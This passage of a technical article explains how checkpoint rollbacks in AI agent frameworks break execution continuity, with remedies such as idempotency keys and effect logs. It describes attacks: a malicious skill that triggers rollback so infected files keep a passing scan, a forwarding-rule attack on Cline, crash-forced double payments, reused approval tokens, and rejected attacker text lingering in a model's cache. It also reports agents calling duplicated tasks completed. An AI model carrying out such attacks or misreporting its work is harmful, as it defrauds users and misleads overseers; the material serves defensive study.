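| After the cleaning | Clean | None |
| After the scan | Clean | Passed |
| After the rollback | Infected | Passed |

An uninterrupted run would never reach the last row. The scan result was correct for the clean files, but the rollback attached it to different ones. This happened without anyone forging the result or altering the checkpoint.

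The researchers carried this out as an attack on Hermes. They wrote a skill that tells the agent to edit the project, check it, and then load a release file that isn't there. Hermes saves the files before an edit, so the editing step creates a checkpoint of the infected version. Loading the missing file fails, and the skill recommends Hermes's own rollback command when this happens. Each instruction looks reasonable, and a recent detector for malicious skills did not flag the skill.

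According to Nous Research, a rollback in Hermes also undoes the last turn of the conversation so that it matches the restored files. This works if the checkpoint comes from the last turn. But if the user restores an older checkpoint, a scan result from an earlier turn stays in the conversation.

The same mismatch can arise by accident. Cline advises users to restore the files but keep the conversation when the conversation has been productive and the code changes broke something. This is often sensible because the agent keeps what it has learned, but it also keeps any statement that the tests passed, even if the code they tested is gone.

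Wu and colleagues call the missing property execution continuity. It requires that everything a restored agent relies on could have been true at the same time in one uninterrupted run. A rollback can break this property by leaving the agent relying on facts that could never have been true together, as in the table. A rollback can also return the agent to a possible state from which it takes a step that no uninterrupted run would allow, such as paying an invoice twice under one approval.

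### What the agent continues from

In Wu and colleagues' formal model, a rollback returns the components that the checkpoint covers (the set *K*) to their saved states but leaves the other components and the outside world as they are.

In the malware case, *K* contains only the files. The rollback restores them exactly to the infected version in the checkpoint, but the conversation, which is outside *K*, still includes the passing scan. Execution continuity depends on all three parts, so checking only the restored part can't establish it.

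Researchers who restore agents for experiments check the restored part carefully. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from errors, compares recorded tool outputs, database values and hashes (short fingerprints of data) before letting the model act. Such checks catch a damaged copy, but they would miss an infection already in the saved files, because the hashes would match. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), which restores whole containers including a browser's memory, warns that its checks don't prove that two states are equivalent or guarantee the same later behavior once outside services are involved.

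Even if *K* included every component, the outside world could still have changed since the harness saved the checkpoint.

### Five ways to break continuity

A checkpoint has missing internal state when it leaves out a component that the resumed work depends on. The component may be newer than the checkpoint, as the scan result was, or older. Suppose an agent validates a deployment manifest, a file that tells servers what to run, and the framework's checkpoint records that the validation passed. The machine then crashes, and the workspace is restored from its original template. The restored agent deploys a manifest that nobody validated. Leaving out a component does no harm if nothing later depends on it. Zhang and colleagues rely on this when they remove a sandbox between actions.

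Internal state is inconsistent when the rollback restores all the needed components, but from different moments. Wu and colleagues use a test from distributed systems theory, which requires that if one saved component reflects an event, the others reflect everything that led to it. For example, an agent patches a vulnerable file and tests the patch. If the rollback restores the conversation from after the tests but the files from before the patch, the conversation reflects tests of a patch the files no longer contain. The agent may then submit the vulnerable file.

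A harness can avoid saving such a mixture by stopping everything first. Guo and colleagues designed Planarian to wait for running commands and outside calls to finish, block new ones and freeze the sandbox while it saves. But Planarian deliberately keeps the whole conversation after a rollback, because cutting it back would delete the record of what had already failed. It adds a notice of the rollback, with a description of the restored state and the results of earlier attempts.

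The notice lets the model discount an old scan result, but the model might not do so. In the malware case, it would be safer to store the hash of the scanned files with the result. The release program could then compare that hash with the hash of the files it is about to publish, without relying on the model's judgment.

The assumptions in a checkpoint are normally correct when the harness saves it, but they may be wrong by the time of the rollback because external state has changed. For example, an agent might hold a list of current employees to whom it sends confidential documents. If someone leaves the company after the save, the rollback restores the old list, and the agent sends the next document to a former employee.

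Wu and colleagues turned this into an attack on Cline. The agent in their test works with a disposable mailbox for experiments and a real one that it should only read. The mail service remembers which mailbox is active and applies every new forwarding rule to that one. The attack has four steps:

1. Cline saves a checkpoint just before the agent creates a forwarding rule in the test mailbox. The agent then creates the rule there, as intended.
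2. The agent switches to the real mailbox for a compatibility check.
3. The check uses a service that the attacker controls, and it returns an error. The user restores the conversation to the checkpoint, where the rule still seems to be missing.
4. The agent creates the rule again. The real mailbox is still active, so the service starts forwarding real mail.

The attacker's service could not change either mailbox itself. The attack would fail if each request named its mailbox instead of relying on whichever was active. Agents often rely on this kind of context. In the test runs, 1,357 phrases tied saved state to its surroundings, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. After a rollback, the same words refer to something else. Saving an exact time, version or account number removes the ambiguity and takes almost no extra work.

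Planarian can undo the agent's changes to an outside database, but it guarantees consistency only if nobody else changes the data the agent uses. The shop's production database can't meet that condition because customers place orders all night.

An agent can also make different decisions when it repeats work after a rollback, because the model usually chooses its words partly at random and outside services may give new answers. For example, a release agent runs a random sample of a project's tests. One test finds a defect, but the run crashes before anything records the result. After the rollback, the agent draws a sample without that test and releases the faulty version.

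Someone who can trigger rollbacks can rerun a random check until it gives the result they want. Suppose the check catches a defect 90% of the time. A faulty version then has a 10% chance of passing a single run, but the chance that it passes at least one of ten independent runs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Replays also go wrong when a test result or approval from the original attempt still counts after the agent has taken another path. Wu and colleagues found that paths diverged when the restored state was ambiguous about, for example, the order of the steps, what counted as success or which software was installed. A checkpoint that specifies these details narrows what the agent can do next. *SecondChance* separates restoring a checkpoint from replaying a finished run because a command that uses the network may return a different result the second time.

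The remaining failure is an unrecorded external effect, where the agent changes something outside the recovery boundary and the rollback erases its record of the change. Suppose an agent requests a new cloud credential and crashes before writing down its identifier. After the rollback it requests another and manages that one. The original credential still works, but nobody is tracking it. An agent without a record of an action may also repeat it. A third attack by Wu and colleagues, on LangGraph, caused a double payment this way. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) found that agent frameworks differ on which completed work a resume should repeat.

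Some systems roll back only one part of an agent's work. Even if they restore that part perfectly, it may no longer match the rest. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that reads three people's calendars, proposes meeting times, picks one and sends invitations. It then turns out that the calendar data was out of date. The software lets the assistant go back and redo the proposals, but the invitations have already gone out and may name a time that is not on the new list.

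Before rolling back an output, the recovery system DART checks whether finished work has already used it. If so, DART refuses the partial rollback and reruns the whole task. In its tests, DART handled all such cases correctly, while restoring only the failed part led to errors. Developers have to describe in advance what each part of the work reads and produces, so the method suits agents with a fixed workflow better than ones that plan as they go. A rerun also doesn't withdraw invitations already sent, so somebody still has to do that.

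### How often restores break continuity

Wu and colleagues measured how common the five failures are using 347 task runs from two public benchmarks. Terminal-Bench, which covers programming, system configuration, security and other command-line work, supplied 241, and AgentBench supplied 106, with command-line tasks, database tasks and a simulated household. They ran every task on LangGraph, CrewAI (another agent framework), Hermes, Cline and E2B, for 1,735 executions in total. On E2B, they requested a snapshot after every tool call.

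AI agents then analyzed each execution, reconstructing which steps depended on which state and flagging possible failures. They restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own rollback function and checked whether the failures occurred. To test whether replays led to different decisions, they repeated the work after the checkpoint three times.

The table shows the share of executions with each failure. One execution can have several failures, so the rates in a column can add up to more than 100%.

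| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | 86% | 95% | 73% | 82% | 0% | 67.2% |
| Inconsistent internal state | 0% | 0% | 69% | 72% | 0% | 28.2% |
| Changed external state | 29% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 16% | 11.4% |
| Replay that decides differently | 66% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 50% | 67.7% |
| Unrecorded external effect | 5% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% | 2.3% |

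The averages combine very different results. Without E2B, the rate of missing internal state would be 84%. LangGraph and CrewAI save only their own framework state, so they often leave out files that the later work needs. But they save all of that state at one point, so they had no inconsistent internal state. Hermes and Cline also save files, which somewhat reduces missing state, but they can restore the files and the conversation to different moments. CrewAI's 0% for changed external state probably comes from the test set-up, since the paper attributes it to checkpoints saved before the agent had looked at any external state.

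E2B had neither kind of internal failure because everything in a snapshot comes from the same moment, but this result depends on where the conversation is stored. Guo and colleagues classify E2B as restoring the sandbox without the agent's context. If the shop ran its harness outside the sandbox and restored only the sandbox, the infected files could return while the passing scan stayed in the conversation. To prevent this, the shop would have to restore the matching conversation as well or run the harness inside the sandbox, which would make every snapshot more sensitive. According to the same comparison, DeltaBox keeps the agent's context consistent with the restored sandbox.

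These rates measure hazards, and most of the cases they count would harm nobody. Wu and colleagues count a piece of state as security-relevant if changing it can make the task fail or alter its outcome. Under this definition, an agent that gives a different answer to a database question after a rollback has a security failure. The 67.7% for replays therefore largely shows that a language model often does something different when it restarts from the same point, and sometimes the new attempt will be better.

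The researchers also tried to build an attack on each of a sample of 30 confirmed failures, and all 30 attacks succeeded. This is good evidence that someone could exploit many of these hazards. However, every attack assumed that the user had installed a malicious skill, and an attacker who has managed that can often do damage without any rollback.

Because the checkpoints were chosen at random, the rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary crashes. A harness that resumes after a crash normally uses the latest checkpoint, so there is little later work to repeat or contradict. Restoring a random checkpoint is more like a user noticing a mistake late and going back a long way.

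The 2.3% rate of unrecorded external effects (40 executions) is almost certainly too low for agents that work on production systems, because few of the benchmark tasks changed anything at an outside service. The shop's agent does so 40 times a night. In a separate test of 96 workflows built around such changes, recovery went wrong more than 90% of the time.

The study used one model, DeepSeek-v4, both to run the agents and to reconstruct their actions. The researchers checked every result by hand and found that 98.7% of the reported failures were real. The tool slightly overcounted cases of missing internal state and failed to detect about a tenth of the unrecorded external effects. Correcting for these errors would change the rates only to about 65% for missing internal state and 2.6% for unrecorded external effects. Using another model would probably change the replay rate most, because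 the rates for internal state depend mainly on what each system saves and restores.

### A rejected branch in the model server's cache

None of the systems in that study saves the model server's KV cache, which holds the intermediate results of reading the prompt. Zhang and Yang tested what happens when an application removes part of a conversation but the cache still contains it. In the formal model, the cache is a component outside *K* that has kept its newer state.

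To save time, some applications keep a cache handle, a reference to the stored results for one session. On each turn they send only the new text, and the model continues from the stored results. Suppose the agent explores a plan, the user rejects it, and the application deletes the plan from the conversation. If the application keeps using the same handle, the model still continues from results that include the rejected plan, even though the application's log no longer shows it.

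In the main experiment, the model's instructions named "finance-desk" as the approved recipient of a confidential report. Another message named a different recipient, "red-canary", which stood for an attacker. This message arrived as a retrieved document, a tool result or a remark from the user, and it was worded neutrally, suggestively or as a direct order. The application then rejected and deleted the message and asked the model to choose a recipient. Seven open models with 3.8 to 36 billion parameters each faced all nine combinations, making 63 cases.

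A model might make a wrong choice because of leftover text rather than the cache. To isolate the cache's effect, the researchers compared runs in which the model received exactly the same final sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and only the cache differed. They also included two runs without any earlier cache for comparison.

| Condition | What the cache already contained | What the model then read | Chose the attacker |
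|---|---|---|---|
| Old cache kept | Instructions, task and rejected message | The final request | 25 of 63 |
| Cache rebuilt | Instructions and task | The final request | 0 of 63 |
| Full restart | Nothing | Instructions, task and final request | 0 of 63 |
| Rejected message never deleted | Nothing | Instructions, task, rejected message and final request | 25 of 63 |

With the old cache, the models made the same choice in every case as when the message was still in the prompt, so deleting it from the conversation had no effect. The attacker's name did not appear in the final text in any of the 63 cases, so a person reading the request would have found no reason for the choice.

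The old cache was also longer than the rebuilt one, and the extra length alone might have caused the wrong choices. To rule this out, the researchers replaced only the attacker's name in the cached text with the same number of neutral tokens. All 25 wrong choices disappeared.

The models differed widely. Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B chose the attacker in all nine of their cases, Granite-3.3-8B in six and Qwen2.5-14B in one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Phi-4 and Seed-OSS-36B never did. These models are small compared with the leading ones, so the total of 25 out of 63 is weak evidence of how often a leading model would make the wrong choice. The resistant models also had the rejected message in their cache, but they ignored it, just as they did when it was in the prompt. An operator can't be sure that they would also ignore the next message.

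Even neutral wording, which stated the recipient without instructing the model, changed the choice in 7 of 21 cases, so this may happen without an attacker. If the shop's manager rejects a draft refund list because it names the wrong customers, and the agent drafts a new one in the same session, the rejected names could still influence the new list.

The main experiment always used each model's most likely output, so it gave one fixed result per case and did not show how results vary by chance. Zhang and Yang repeated it with random sampling on Phi-3.5-mini. With the old cache, the model chose the attacker in 358 of 360 runs, and with a rebuilt cache it never did. They also tested other decisions, including payments, file deletions and credential uploads. In the four models that had made wrong choices before, the old cache changed 128 of 180 decisions.

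A proper rollback function doesn't solve the problem. The researchers used LangGraph to return to a checkpoint without the rejected message and confirmed that the message was gone from the saved conversation. The five models they tested still chose the attacker in 25 of 45 cases. The failure comes from combining the two systems, because LangGraph doesn't guarantee that the server's cache will be restored, and the server is designed to reuse cached results.

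The problem affects only sessions that keep a cache handle. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, avoid it by matching stored results to the text of each request. The ordinary way of continuing a conversation in Hugging Face's Transformers library keeps a handle, and the problem appeared there without any special code. Outsiders can't see how the internal caches of companies that sell access to models behave, and Zhang and Yang list those caches as unknown.

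### Repairing the cache

The repair takes little time because the application only has to fix one session. It can rebuild the cache from the remaining conversation, cut the old cache back to the point before the rejected branch, or reload a copy saved at that point. In the tests, each method eliminated all the wrong choices. The researchers estimate that on a server shared by 64 customers, rebuilding one session adds about 0.1 seconds of waiting, while clearing everyone's cache adds about 6.5 seconds in total across all 64. They extrapolated these times from short prompts on one system, so the figures will differ elsewhere. For a single session with a very long conversation, rebuilding took about 1.6 seconds, as long as clearing everything, so cutting the cache back may be better.

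Telling the model to ignore rejected content only partly works. The instruction reduced wrong choices from 25 to 14 out of 45, and GLM-4-9B still made the wrong choice in all nine of its cases. Nothing in the cache marks the text as rejected, so the model cannot identify which part to ignore.

An operator also needs to know when a rollback has left the old cache in place. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the harness store the identifier of the server's cache with every checkpoint, so that a program can compare it with the current identifier after a rollback. They tested this as part of a broader logging system on 240 simulated runs, half of them with planted faults. In 20 of the runs, the fault was an old cache that remained after a rollback. The full system detected 98.3% of the faults with no false alarms, while a log of tool calls alone detected 16.7% and missed the old caches. Shah and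 Kathrotia planted the kinds of fault that their records were meant to reveal, so the system would probably detect a smaller share in real use.

If a provider hides its cache, the harness can't make this comparison. Shah and Kathrotia suggest resending the whole conversation without using any stored session, or putting new text at the start so that the server finds no match. Either way, the model has to read everything again, which takes longer and usually costs more. For the shop's agent, the extra time and expense are worth it after a rollback, especially if its next step is to issue a refund.

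## Repeated actions and revived approvals after a rollback

Rebuilding the model server's cache corrects what the model reads after a rollback, but it doesn't stop the agent from repeating refunds it has already issued.

### The output commit problem

Engineers ran into this problem long before language models. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) reviews ways to recover a group of programs that exchange messages. If one program returns to a checkpoint, others may have to go back too, so that their states stay consistent. But rolling back the programs can't undo their effects outside the group. A printer can't take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't recover money it has given to a customer.

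Before such a system sends anything out, it must ensure it can recover the state it is sending from, whatever fails afterwards. This is the output commit problem, which the survey traces to a 1985 paper by Strom and Yemini. For example, if a cash machine pays out $100 and crashes before saving the withdrawal, it restarts with the $100 still in the customer's account. In Strom and Yemini's patented method, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, the system holds back an outgoing message until it has logged every earlier message that led to it.

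Many of these systems recover by replay. A program that starts from the same state mostly does the same thing again, unless events such as incoming messages or interrupts change what it does. If a log contains all of those events, the system can restart from a checkpoint, replay them in order and reach the state just before the crash. The replay may send a message to the outside a second time, but the message will be identical, so the receiver may be able to recognize it as a duplicate.

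For an agent, every model response is an event of this kind. A harness could log each response and replay it, but the frameworks that Wu and colleagues reviewed generally call the model again.

### Why a rollback defeats idempotency keys

Ordinary programs usually handle repeated requests with an idempotency key, the identifier that the shop's refund script attached to each request. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents on a simulated billing service that follows the rules of the payment company Stripe. Repeating a key with the same details returns the original result, while different details produce an error. If a request times out, the program can't tell whether the payment went through, but it can safely resend the request with the same key.

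This works because the program repeats itself exactly. A careful programmer saves the key before sending the request, so it is still there after a crash.

An agent may generate the key itself when it writes the tool call. A rollback to a checkpoint before the call removes the key from the conversation, so the model generates another. The provider has no record of the new key, so it treats the request as a new payment. Zheng and colleagues point out that even setting the model to always choose its most likely output doesn't guarantee the same text, because rounding in the graphics chips varies between runs.

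Li's results suggest that agents handle keys well while they can still read them. The study covers 25,930 runs in which simulated services timed out or failed, with no rollbacks. When Li changed the rules so that every service accepted keys, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In one group of tests, the agent retried while its first request was still in progress. All 432 retries that reused the original key were harmless. In two other retries, the agent made up a new key, and both caused a duplicate. Agents probably changed the key so rarely because the old one was still in their conversation, and a rollback removes it.

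### The shop's 40 refunds

In the LangGraph version of the shop's agent, one node issues all the refunds, so the latest checkpoint while it runs is from just after the manager's approval. Suppose the harness crashes after refund 23. When it resumes from that checkpoint, the saved state has 40 approved refunds and none issued, so it starts again from the first.

The shop could let the model write the keys, or the harness could compute each key as a hash of the ticket and order numbers, which the rollback doesn't change.

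| | Keys written by the model | Keys computed by the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Requests before the crash | 23 | 23 |
| Requests after the rollback | 40 | 40 |
| Requests the provider recognizes as repeats | 0 | 23 |
| Refunds paid | 63 | 40 |
| Customers refunded twice | 23 | 0 |

If refund 24 was in progress when the harness crashed, repeating it with the model's keys could create a 24th duplicate. The harness's keys prevent that duplicate whether or not the refund went through.

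Automatic restarts make the problem worse. Suppose the record for order 24 is malformed and crashes the harness every time. If the platform restarts the run three times, the first 23 customers each get four refunds, for a total of 69 extra refunds.

The key should contain only values that the model can't vary. If it included the amount and the model calculated a slightly different one after the rollback, the key would change and the customer would get both refunds. Without the amount in the key, a provider with Stripe's rules rejects the second request, and someone can look into the difference. If a customer is later owed another refund on the same order, the new ticket number produces a new key.

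Adding the time to the key is also risky. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a hash of the agent's identifier, the type of action, its details and a "timestamp bucket", the block of time in which the request falls. The time block presumably lets an agent repeat an action on purpose later. But if the blocks last an hour and the rollback happens 15 minutes after the refunds, the repeats have a one in four chance of falling into the next block and getting new keys. All 23 refunds go out within a minute or two, so usually either all or none would be duplicated.

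Models can also choose the wrong key when no rollback has happened. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key for a retry together with an extra one. The model used the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when they described the extra one as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when they called it a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly every time. An operator could use a better model, but it is simpler for the harness to attach the key and replace any key the model supplies on a retry, as Li recommends.

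### When someone causes the crash

The recipient of a payment may gain by crashing the agent that sent it. In the main example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob, who also runs the service that confirms receipts. The agent makes the transfer with a unique reference number and asks Bob's service for confirmation, but the service returns a malformed response that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent sends the money again with a new reference number, so Bob receives $1,000 in total. He can do this repeatedly, and each transfer looks legitimate in the bank's records.

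The researchers tested this on Claude Code, running the open model Qwen3-32B, with a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. All 10 runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. With so few runs, the true rate of duplicates after a restore could be as low as about 70%, and the researchers tested only one model. But the result probably doesn't depend much on the model, since any model that makes up a long random reference is very unlikely to make up the same one twice.

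Wu and colleagues made a LangGraph workflow pay an invoice twice on a single approval. The same node pays the invoice and fetches the receipt, and the attacker controls the service that supplies the receipt. The user approves the invoice, LangGraph saves a checkpoint and the payment goes through. The attacker's service then returns an error, so the node never finishes and LangGraph never saves a record of the payment. After recovery, the approved invoice still appears unpaid, so the node pays it again. Putting the payment and the receipt in separate nodes would stop this version of the attack, but a crash just after the payment would still cause a duplicate.

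Zheng and colleagues also found that none of the 12 agent frameworks they examined ensures that each tool call takes effect exactly once. Users had reported related problems in all 12, such as CrewAI resending emails and the automation tool n8n repeating charges. These reports come mostly from forums and bug trackers, so they don't show how often these problems occur.

### One approval used many times

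A rollback can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which a customer, Alice, makes a legitimate request to have her data deleted, and an employee asks an agent to do it. A manager's approval gives the agent a single-use token, and the agent deletes the data. The employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval. The agent has the token again and no memory of using it, and the employee tells it to delete Bob's data instead.

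Whether a reused token works depends on how the server checks it. When the server checked only the signature, both attempts in the researchers' test succeeded. When it kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt. Two attempts are very few, but a server that keeps no record of use cannot distinguish a reused token from a new one.

Even a framework that records approvals can let one through twice if two processes resume the same run at once. Khan found this while testing five frameworks for *Resume Means Resume*, which sets out six properties that a framework should have when it resumes a run:

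| Property | What it requires | Failures in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | A resumed run continues from the last saved state | CrewAI rebuilt its state from the initial values |
| Effect exactly-once | No external effect happens twice on the same branch | LangGraph and CrewAI repeated completed work after a crash |
| Fork determinism | If someone returns to a question and answers it differently, the new branch follows the new answer | LangGraph followed the old answer |
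| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save a state with the wrong structure | LangGraph saved one without an error |
| Consume-once | Only one resume can use an approval | LangGraph, when several processes resumed at once |
| Recovery determinism | Two recoveries from the same saved state make the same decisions | None found, but Khan tested only LangGraph |

The other three frameworks were LlamaIndex Workflows, AutoGen AgentChat and pydantic-graph. In one of its modes, LlamaIndex Workflows repeats the start of an interrupted step, as its documentation warns. The version of pydantic-graph that Khan tested couldn't resume after a crash in the middle of a node, so it never repeated work. Most of the tests used scripted steps instead of a language model, so the results reflect the frameworks themselves. They apply to versions from July 2026, and developers may have fixed some of the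 problems since.

The repeated work in CrewAI would be hard to notice. In one test, a step finished, the next step crashed, and the restored run repeated the first step. The final state was still correct because CrewAI had rebuilt it from scratch. If the first step had charged a customer's card, the customer would have paid twice while the saved state looked normal.

Simultaneous resumes can happen without an attacker. Van Dongen, in *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency*, gives the examples of a user who clicks a button twice and a process presumed dead that wakes up while its replacement is running. Khan had between 2 and 16 processes resume the same paused LangGraph run, up to 25 milliseconds apart. Over 400 trials, the approved action should have happened 400 times but happened 2,628 times. With 16 processes and no delay between them, one approval led to 16 actions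 in all ten trials, on both databases tested.

This happens because LangGraph runs the node if the saved state shows the approval still waiting for an answer, and it doesn't permanently record the answer until the step ends. Any process that arrives before then also finds the approval unused. In a test with four processes and a node that took two seconds, all four acted even when they arrived up to a second apart. If the shop put the approval and the 40 refunds in one node, a second resume at any point before the last refund finished could issue them all again. A short node that handles only the approval would leave much less time for this.

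Khan's first repair made each process claim the approval when it saved the answer. One process succeeded, but the others had already carried out the action by the time they got an error. The second repair makes each process claim the approval when it reads the saved state, using a database entry that only one process can create. The action then happened once in each of the ten trials on both databases, and the repair also worked when the two processes were on different machines. The repair is optional because a program that only inspects a paused run would otherwise use up the approval.

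If a manager says yes, and someone later returns to the same checkpoint and says no, LangGraph still follows the earlier yes. This happened in all 80 runs with two Claude models. LangGraph reuses the recorded answer so that a repeated answer has no further effect, which is sensible when a network delivers a message twice.

Khan proves that a framework can't always handle a repeated approval correctly unless the message carries a label. A second "yes" identical to the first may be an accidental copy, which the framework should ignore, or a deliberate request to run a new branch, which it should act on. The framework receives the same input either way, so whatever it does will be wrong in one of the cases. A resume request should therefore include a flag for a deliberate new attempt.

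### Saving before or after the action

Saving progress at the right moment may not be enough for the harness to avoid duplicates. Wu and colleagues tested the two possible orders on 96 small workflows, each of which changes something at an outside service. In one version, the workflow acts and then saves, and in the other, it saves the action as done and then acts. They caused a failure between the two operations every time, let the framework recover, and counted the run as failed if the framework repeated an action that had happened or skipped one that hadn't.

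| Type of action | Workflows | Wrong when acting first | Wrong when saving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or changing a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| All | 96 | 90 | 93 |

An agent that pays before saving a checkpoint risks paying twice, while one that saves first risks never paying. The rates are high because every run failed at the worst possible moment, so they don't show how often these errors happen in practice.

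If the shop's 40 refunds take 80 seconds and the harness crashes by accident about once in every 24 hours of running, the chance of a crash during the refunds is roughly 80 / 86,400, or about 0.09% a night. That is about one night in three years. A company with 300 such agents would see it about every four nights. An attacker like Bob could also cause a crash deliberately.

The harness can do better by recording the order, amount and key before it sends each refund request, and the result afterwards. If it crashes in between, it finds an entry with no result after a restart and sends that request again with the same key. The provider ignores the repeat if the first request went through and pays the refund if it didn't.

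### What each remedy does about the 23 refunds

| Remedy | What happens after the shop's rollback | What the remedy depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Keys set by the harness | The provider ignores the 23 repeats | A provider that accepts keys |
| Effect log | The harness skips the 23 refunds and continues with the next | A log that the rollback doesn't touch |
| Approvals consumed at the issuer | The issuer refuses the 23 repeats | A check that every refund has to pass |
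| Staged actions | The harness rebuilds the list before any refund has gone out | Later steps that don't need the results |
| Compensating actions | The shop takes the 23 extra refunds back | A way to reverse each action |

Keys take the least work of these where a provider supports them, but many services don't accept them. In Li's simulated services, only two of the eleven kinds of write that could cause duplicates accepted a key, and Li thinks many real services are worse. Email is a common example.

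If a service doesn't accept keys, the agent can check whether an action happened before repeating it, but Li proves that checking alone can't be enough. Suppose a payment request times out and the agent finds no sign of the payment. The request may never have arrived, or it may still be on its way, and the agent can't tell which. To finish the task in the first case, it has to send the request again, which causes a duplicate payment in the second. In Li's tests, leading models duplicated 56% of the requests that were still on their way.

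Waiting before checking helps if the operator knows how long a request can take. When requests took 90 seconds to arrive, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. With keys on every service and a program that attached them automatically, 94% of runs gave the right result in about a minute and a half. Checking is probably more reliable when someone rolls back hours later, because the original request has almost certainly arrived by then.

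Keys can also block a correction. Suppose the shop rolls back because the agent refunded the wrong amounts. The new requests reuse the same keys with different amounts, so the provider rejects them. This is safer than refunding twice, but a person then has to decide how much each customer is still owed and open a new ticket for it.

An effect log works with services that don't accept keys, because the harness checks its own record before acting. The log has to be stored outside the state that a rollback restores, and the harness has to write an entry before each action, for the reason the ordering experiment shows. With these services, the log leaves at most one uncertain refund after a crash, instead of 23, and a person can look that one up.

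Some companies sell this as "durable execution". The software logs the result of each step. After a crash, it reruns the program but returns the logged results for finished steps. In a post from Restate, which sells such a system, van Dongen describes a tool that is meant to call an outside service, send an email and write to a database, but crashes after the email. Restarting from a checkpoint runs all three steps from the beginning, while durable execution continues with the database write. DBOS, a similar system, passed every test Khan ran but took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to act on an approval.

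Durable execution doesn't remove the uncertainty about a step that was running when the program crashed. *Agent libOS* (2026), which presents a system for running agents, notes that the correctness proof for Microsoft's Durable Functions excludes outside calls, because retrying them can produce visible duplicates.

A log is also harder to use when the agent takes a different path after the rollback. If the restored agent asks to refund order 1017 with a slightly different note to the customer, the harness has to determine whether this is the same refund. Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, which would sit between the agent and its tools, log every irreversible action and use a small language model to compare new requests with the log. If a request means the same as an earlier one, ACRFence would return the earlier result without acting again. If it differs in something important, such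 as the recipient, ACRFence would block it until someone explicitly starts a new branch. ACRFence would also warn the agent about credentials that have already been used before it tries them.

The researchers haven't built ACRFence, so its error rate is unknown. They note that the comparing model could misjudge a request and that an attacker could try to fool it. For payments, the shop doesn't need a model for this step, because ordinary code can compare the order number, recipient and amount.

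Consuming approvals at the issuer means the service that granted an approval marks it as used in its own records before the action takes place. Rolling back the agent then can't make the approval valid again. The service has to check and mark the approval in one operation, or two simultaneous requests could both pass. If the agent can reach the payment provider directly with its own credential, it can bypass the check.

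If the shop crashes after the issuer has marked a simple single-use approval as used but before the refund goes out, the customer gets no refund until the manager approves it again. The shop can avoid this by having the manager approve a list of 40 keys, each with an amount. A repeated request with a key on the list then counts as the same use, and a request with any other key fails. The list would also have stopped the employee from using Alice's approval for Bob.

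Staging comes closest to Strom and Yemini's method of holding back output. The agent adds refunds to a list instead of issuing them, and a separate program sends them once the harness has saved the list and the manager has approved it. If the agent crashes or someone rolls it back before then, no money has moved. The sending program can also crash, so it still needs keys or a log, but it is a small, ordinary program that does exactly the same thing when rerun. Wu and colleagues mention two research systems, Atomix and Cordon, for committing external effects safely.

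Staging doesn't suit actions whose results the agent needs before it can continue. The agent can stage an email that no later step depends on, but it has to create a server before it can install software on it. A staged list can also go out of date while it waits for approval. If another employee refunds one of the 40 customers by hand that evening, the sending program has to detect it.

### Undoing what has already happened

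Sometimes the duplicate actions have already taken effect, and the operator can only try to reverse them. Database researchers proposed sagas for this in 1987. A saga breaks a long task into small transactions, each with a compensating operation that the system runs to undo its effects if a later step fails. Planarian follows the same idea by running compensating actions when a rollback occurs.

Research systems for agents differ in who writes the compensating actions. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM generates them with a language model when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions taken, and a separate "Undo Agent" reverses them. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes SagaLLM for relying on prompts, because the model can make things up. The list of past actions has to survive the rollback in each design, so compensation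 depends on something like an effect log.

The operator also has to know there is something to undo. When agents in Li's main experiment caused a duplicate, they still reported the task as completed 90% of the time. The shop would have to search the payment provider's records for orders with two refunds.

Many actions have no good reversal. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes by how far someone could undo their effects. It put 115 in the hardest class, which includes sending content to outsiders, because deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. These labels are drafts. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample of 148 with help from an AI system, he agreed with only 75 and put 67 of the tools in a harder class, so the true share of hard cases could be higher.

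Restoring an earlier state can erase changes that someone else has made since. In experiments, putting back an old copy of a file erased a colleague's later edits. Deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added, and the database then looked just as it had before the agent acted. A program can check whether anything has changed since the agent's action and refuse to restore if it has. For text files, it can also merge the two sets of changes if they are in separate paragraphs.

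A compensating action is itself an external effect, so it needs its own key in case the harness crashes during the undo. It may also need authority that the agent doesn't have. To take back the 23 extra refunds, the shop would have to charge 23 customers again, and some would object or have no money on the card. Li counts even a refunded double charge as a duplicate, because the customer was still charged twice. If the refunds were for $20 each, the extra ones cost the shop $460, and letting customers keep it might be cheaper than asking for it back.

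## Recoverability against containment

Idempotency keys and an effect log let the shop roll its agent back without paying anyone twice. They help only if the shop still has a good checkpoint, and keeping one means storing a copy of everything the agent could see, perhaps for weeks.

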